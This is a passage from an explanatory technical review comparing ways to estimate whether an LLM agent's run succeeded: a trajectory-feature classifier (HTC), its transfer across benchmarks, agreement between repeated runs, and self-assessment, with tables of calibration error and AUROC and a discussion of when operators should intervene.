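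The table compares the smaller version of HTC with the average token probability at the last step, after temperature scaling, a recalibration method with one adjustable number.

| Questions | Last step, calibration error | HTC, calibration error | Last step, AUROC | HTC, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.698 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.139 | 0.102 | 0.610 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.436 | 0.031 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

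HTC ranks runs clearly better than the baseline on GPQA and somewhat better on SimpleQA. On HLE its large advantage is almost entirely in calibration. The baseline was at a disadvantage there because temperature scaling, in its usual form, pulls confidences towards 0.5 but can't move them past it. If an agent is confident on questions that it nearly always gets wrong, no temperature can lower its confidence enough. A logistic regression has the constant b, which can lower every estimate at once.

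The length of a run accounts for much of what HTC learns. On 3,446 runs pooled from seven of the sets, all 48 features gave an AUROC of 0.843, while the five structure features, which contain no token probabilities, gave 0.783. Pooling inflates both figures, because a model scores higher if it recognises that a run comes from an easy set. No single set had an AUROC above 0.82.

### Moving a trained model to other tasks

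A team that has no labelled runs might use a model trained on someone else's. Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained HTC on one set of GPT-4.1 runs and applied it unchanged to another. The table compares its results with those of a model trained on the target set.

| Trained on | Applied to | Calibration error | Calibration error, trained on target | AUROC | AUROC, trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
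| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| HLE | MATH500 | 0.748 | 0.048 | 0.698 | 0.816 |

The model's ranking was as good on HLE as on MMLU-Pro, but its calibration was much worse. Agents succeed far less often on HLE, yet the model's confidence remained suited to MMLU-Pro. This change in the success rate explains the pattern more simply than a different kind of reasoning, the explanation Zhang, Xiong and Wu give for the failure.

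If only the success rate differs, an engineer can correct for it. Let π be the success rate in the training runs and π′ the rate on the new tasks. The odds of success, C / (1 − C), then need multiplying by

[π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose 80% of the training runs succeeded but only 10% of the new ones do. The correction then multiplies the odds of success by 0.028, which lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.35 and one of 0.80 to 0.10, without changing the order of the runs. Measuring a success rate near 10% to within five percentage points takes about 140 labelled runs, fewer than HTC used for training on most sets. The correction assumes that successful runs look the same on both sets of tasks, and that failed runs do too. That can't be true from HLE to MATH500, because the ranking also got worse.

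Another option is to train on several task sets at once. A model trained on the other seven sets had a calibration error of 0.118 on GAIA's 165 tasks, slightly better than the 0.142 of a model trained on GAIA itself. Its AUROC was worse, at 0.647 against 0.686. Zhang, Xiong and Wu call the result a step towards a "universal reliability layer", but the model's Brier score on GAIA was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 that a forecast of 0.5 for every run would score.

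### Repeating the task

An agent that reaches the same result every time seems more trustworthy than one whose results vary. Bouchard and Chauhan tested this idea on the same models and tool-using tasks they used to compare aggregation rules. Each agent repeated every task three times with some randomness. The confidence score for the original run was its average agreement with the repeats.

They measured agreement in several ways. One compares the sets of tools that two runs used. If the airline's agent looks up the booking, reads the fare rules, changes the flight and messages the passenger in one run, but skips the fare rules in another, the runs share three of four tools and score 0.75. Another compares the runs' closing messages. In a third, a separate language model reads both records and judges whether the runs reached the same outcome. Where a database check could verify this, 88%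 of the pairs the model judged equivalent were equivalent, and it identified 93% of all equivalent pairs.

The third measure averaged an AUROC of 0.68 on the fifteen pairings of model and domain from *τ²-Bench*. It did best with Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks, where it reached 0.87. With one repeat instead of three, the average was 0.63, so more repeats might help. But a count of the agent's turns averaged 0.66 on the same pairings and requires no extra computation.

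Agreement between runs is a poor guide to success when an agent keeps failing in the same way. The judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs of successful runs, but also in 40% of pairs of failed runs. Tasks that an agent never solved in four attempts had the same average agreement, 0.40, as tasks that it solved only sometimes.

On hard tasks, scoring a run by how often its repeats agree with it can rank failures above successes. If an agent succeeds in one attempt in ten, and two failures reach the same outcome 40% of the time, a successful run agrees with 10% of its repeats and a failed run with 36% (0.9 × 0.4). With gpt-4o-mini on telecom tasks, where 11% of runs succeeded, the AUROC was 0.34.

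Repeats also measure how reliably the agent handles a task, not whether a particular attempt worked. In the earlier mixture of tasks, with success rates of 0.82 and 0.15, knowing which kind of task each run belongs to gives an AUROC of 0.84. More repeats can't improve on that, because they don't distinguish a successful run on a hard task from a failed one.

Repeating single decisions takes less compute but seems less informative. Bouchard and Chauhan replayed gpt-4o-mini's airline runs up to each decision and sampled only the next action, five times. The agent chose the same action as before 92% of the time on average, although it had solved only 24% of the tasks. The best score built from these repeats had an AUROC of 0.59, which can't be distinguished from chance with 12 successes in 50 runs.

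An airline can't let an agent change a passenger's booking four times to see whether the results agree, so the repeated runs need a copy of the database and a simulated passenger. If the simulated passenger behaves differently from one run to the next, agreement falls for reasons unrelated to the agent.

### Asking the model to judge the finished run

Self-assessment needs only one more model call. Bouchard and Chauhan gave each model the rules, the tool descriptions and the record of its own run up to its final action, then asked whether the agent had completed the task. In one version, the confidence is the probability the model gives to the word "true". In the other, the model answers yes or no and states a probability.

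| Method | Extra runs per task | Extra model calls | Average AUROC of the best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.628 |
| Self-assessment | 0 | 1 | 0.691 |
| Agreement between actions | 3 | 0 | 0.705 |
| Agreement between outcomes | 3 | 3 | 0.686 |
| Agreement between closing messages | 3 | 6 | 0.603 |

The last column averages each method's results over all pairings of model and task set, using whichever variant did best on each pairing. This favours methods with more variants, such as token probabilities, which have the most. Agreement between outcomes has only one variant, so the lead of agreement between actions over it may not be real.

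Self-assessment does well on average in the table for little compute, but that average depends heavily on one task set. The version based on the word "true" had an average AUROC of 0.79 on the function-calling tasks of BFCL-v4 but only 0.59 on *τ²-Bench*, where the turn count did better. On airline tasks, its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.66.

The capable models were also underconfident. On airline tasks, MiniMax-M3 succeeded 74% of the time, but the calibration error of its "true" probability was 0.56. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.26 of that error, because only 26% of the runs failed, so most of it must come from underconfidence. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it lists several reasons to count a run as a failure and none to count it as a success. A fitted curve could correct the low numbers, but for models whose AUROC is near 0.5 it would help no more than it did for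 Llama's forecasts.

### Labels, timing and finding the faulty step

These estimates don't assume that steps are independent or require a definition of a correct step. Calibrating one requires only the result of each run, not a label for every step, but the runs have to come from similar tasks. Self-assessment and agreement between repeated runs can rank runs without labels, but turning their scores into probabilities still requires some labels.

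It is also hard to tell from a single number where a run went wrong. HTC's weights show which features predict failure across many runs, such as a hesitant ending, but not that the agent misread the fare rules in a particular run. Written doubts are more helpful. In the household example, the agent's note mentioned the missing lamp. But an agent can't describe a problem it hasn't noticed, and the most damaging mistakes often go unnoticed.

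HTC, self-assessment and agreement with repeats all score a complete run, after the forbidden flight change has gone through. Zhang, Xiong and Wu argue that their features could also give early warnings if computed on the run so far, and prove that the best possible prediction never gets worse with each step. The proof assumes that the features of a longer run contain those of a shorter one. This doesn't hold for averages, because the average over the first five steps can't be calculated from the average over six. Zhang, Xiong and Wu have not yet tested a version that works during a run.

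If the airline has a safe copy of its system, the agent could attempt the change several times there before the real run. A person would handle the request if the outcomes differed. These repeats would delay every request, but the airline would have time to act on the results.

Running forecasts and stored doubts are available while the agent works, but even a well-calibrated forecast doesn't tell an operator when to step in. Lin and colleagues argue that this decision should depend on how much an intervention would change the outcome. If the agent's chance of success is 0.1 after an irreversible mistake, stopping it will not rescue the task. If the chance is 0.6 just before the agent changes the ticket, asking the passenger a question might raise it to 0.9.
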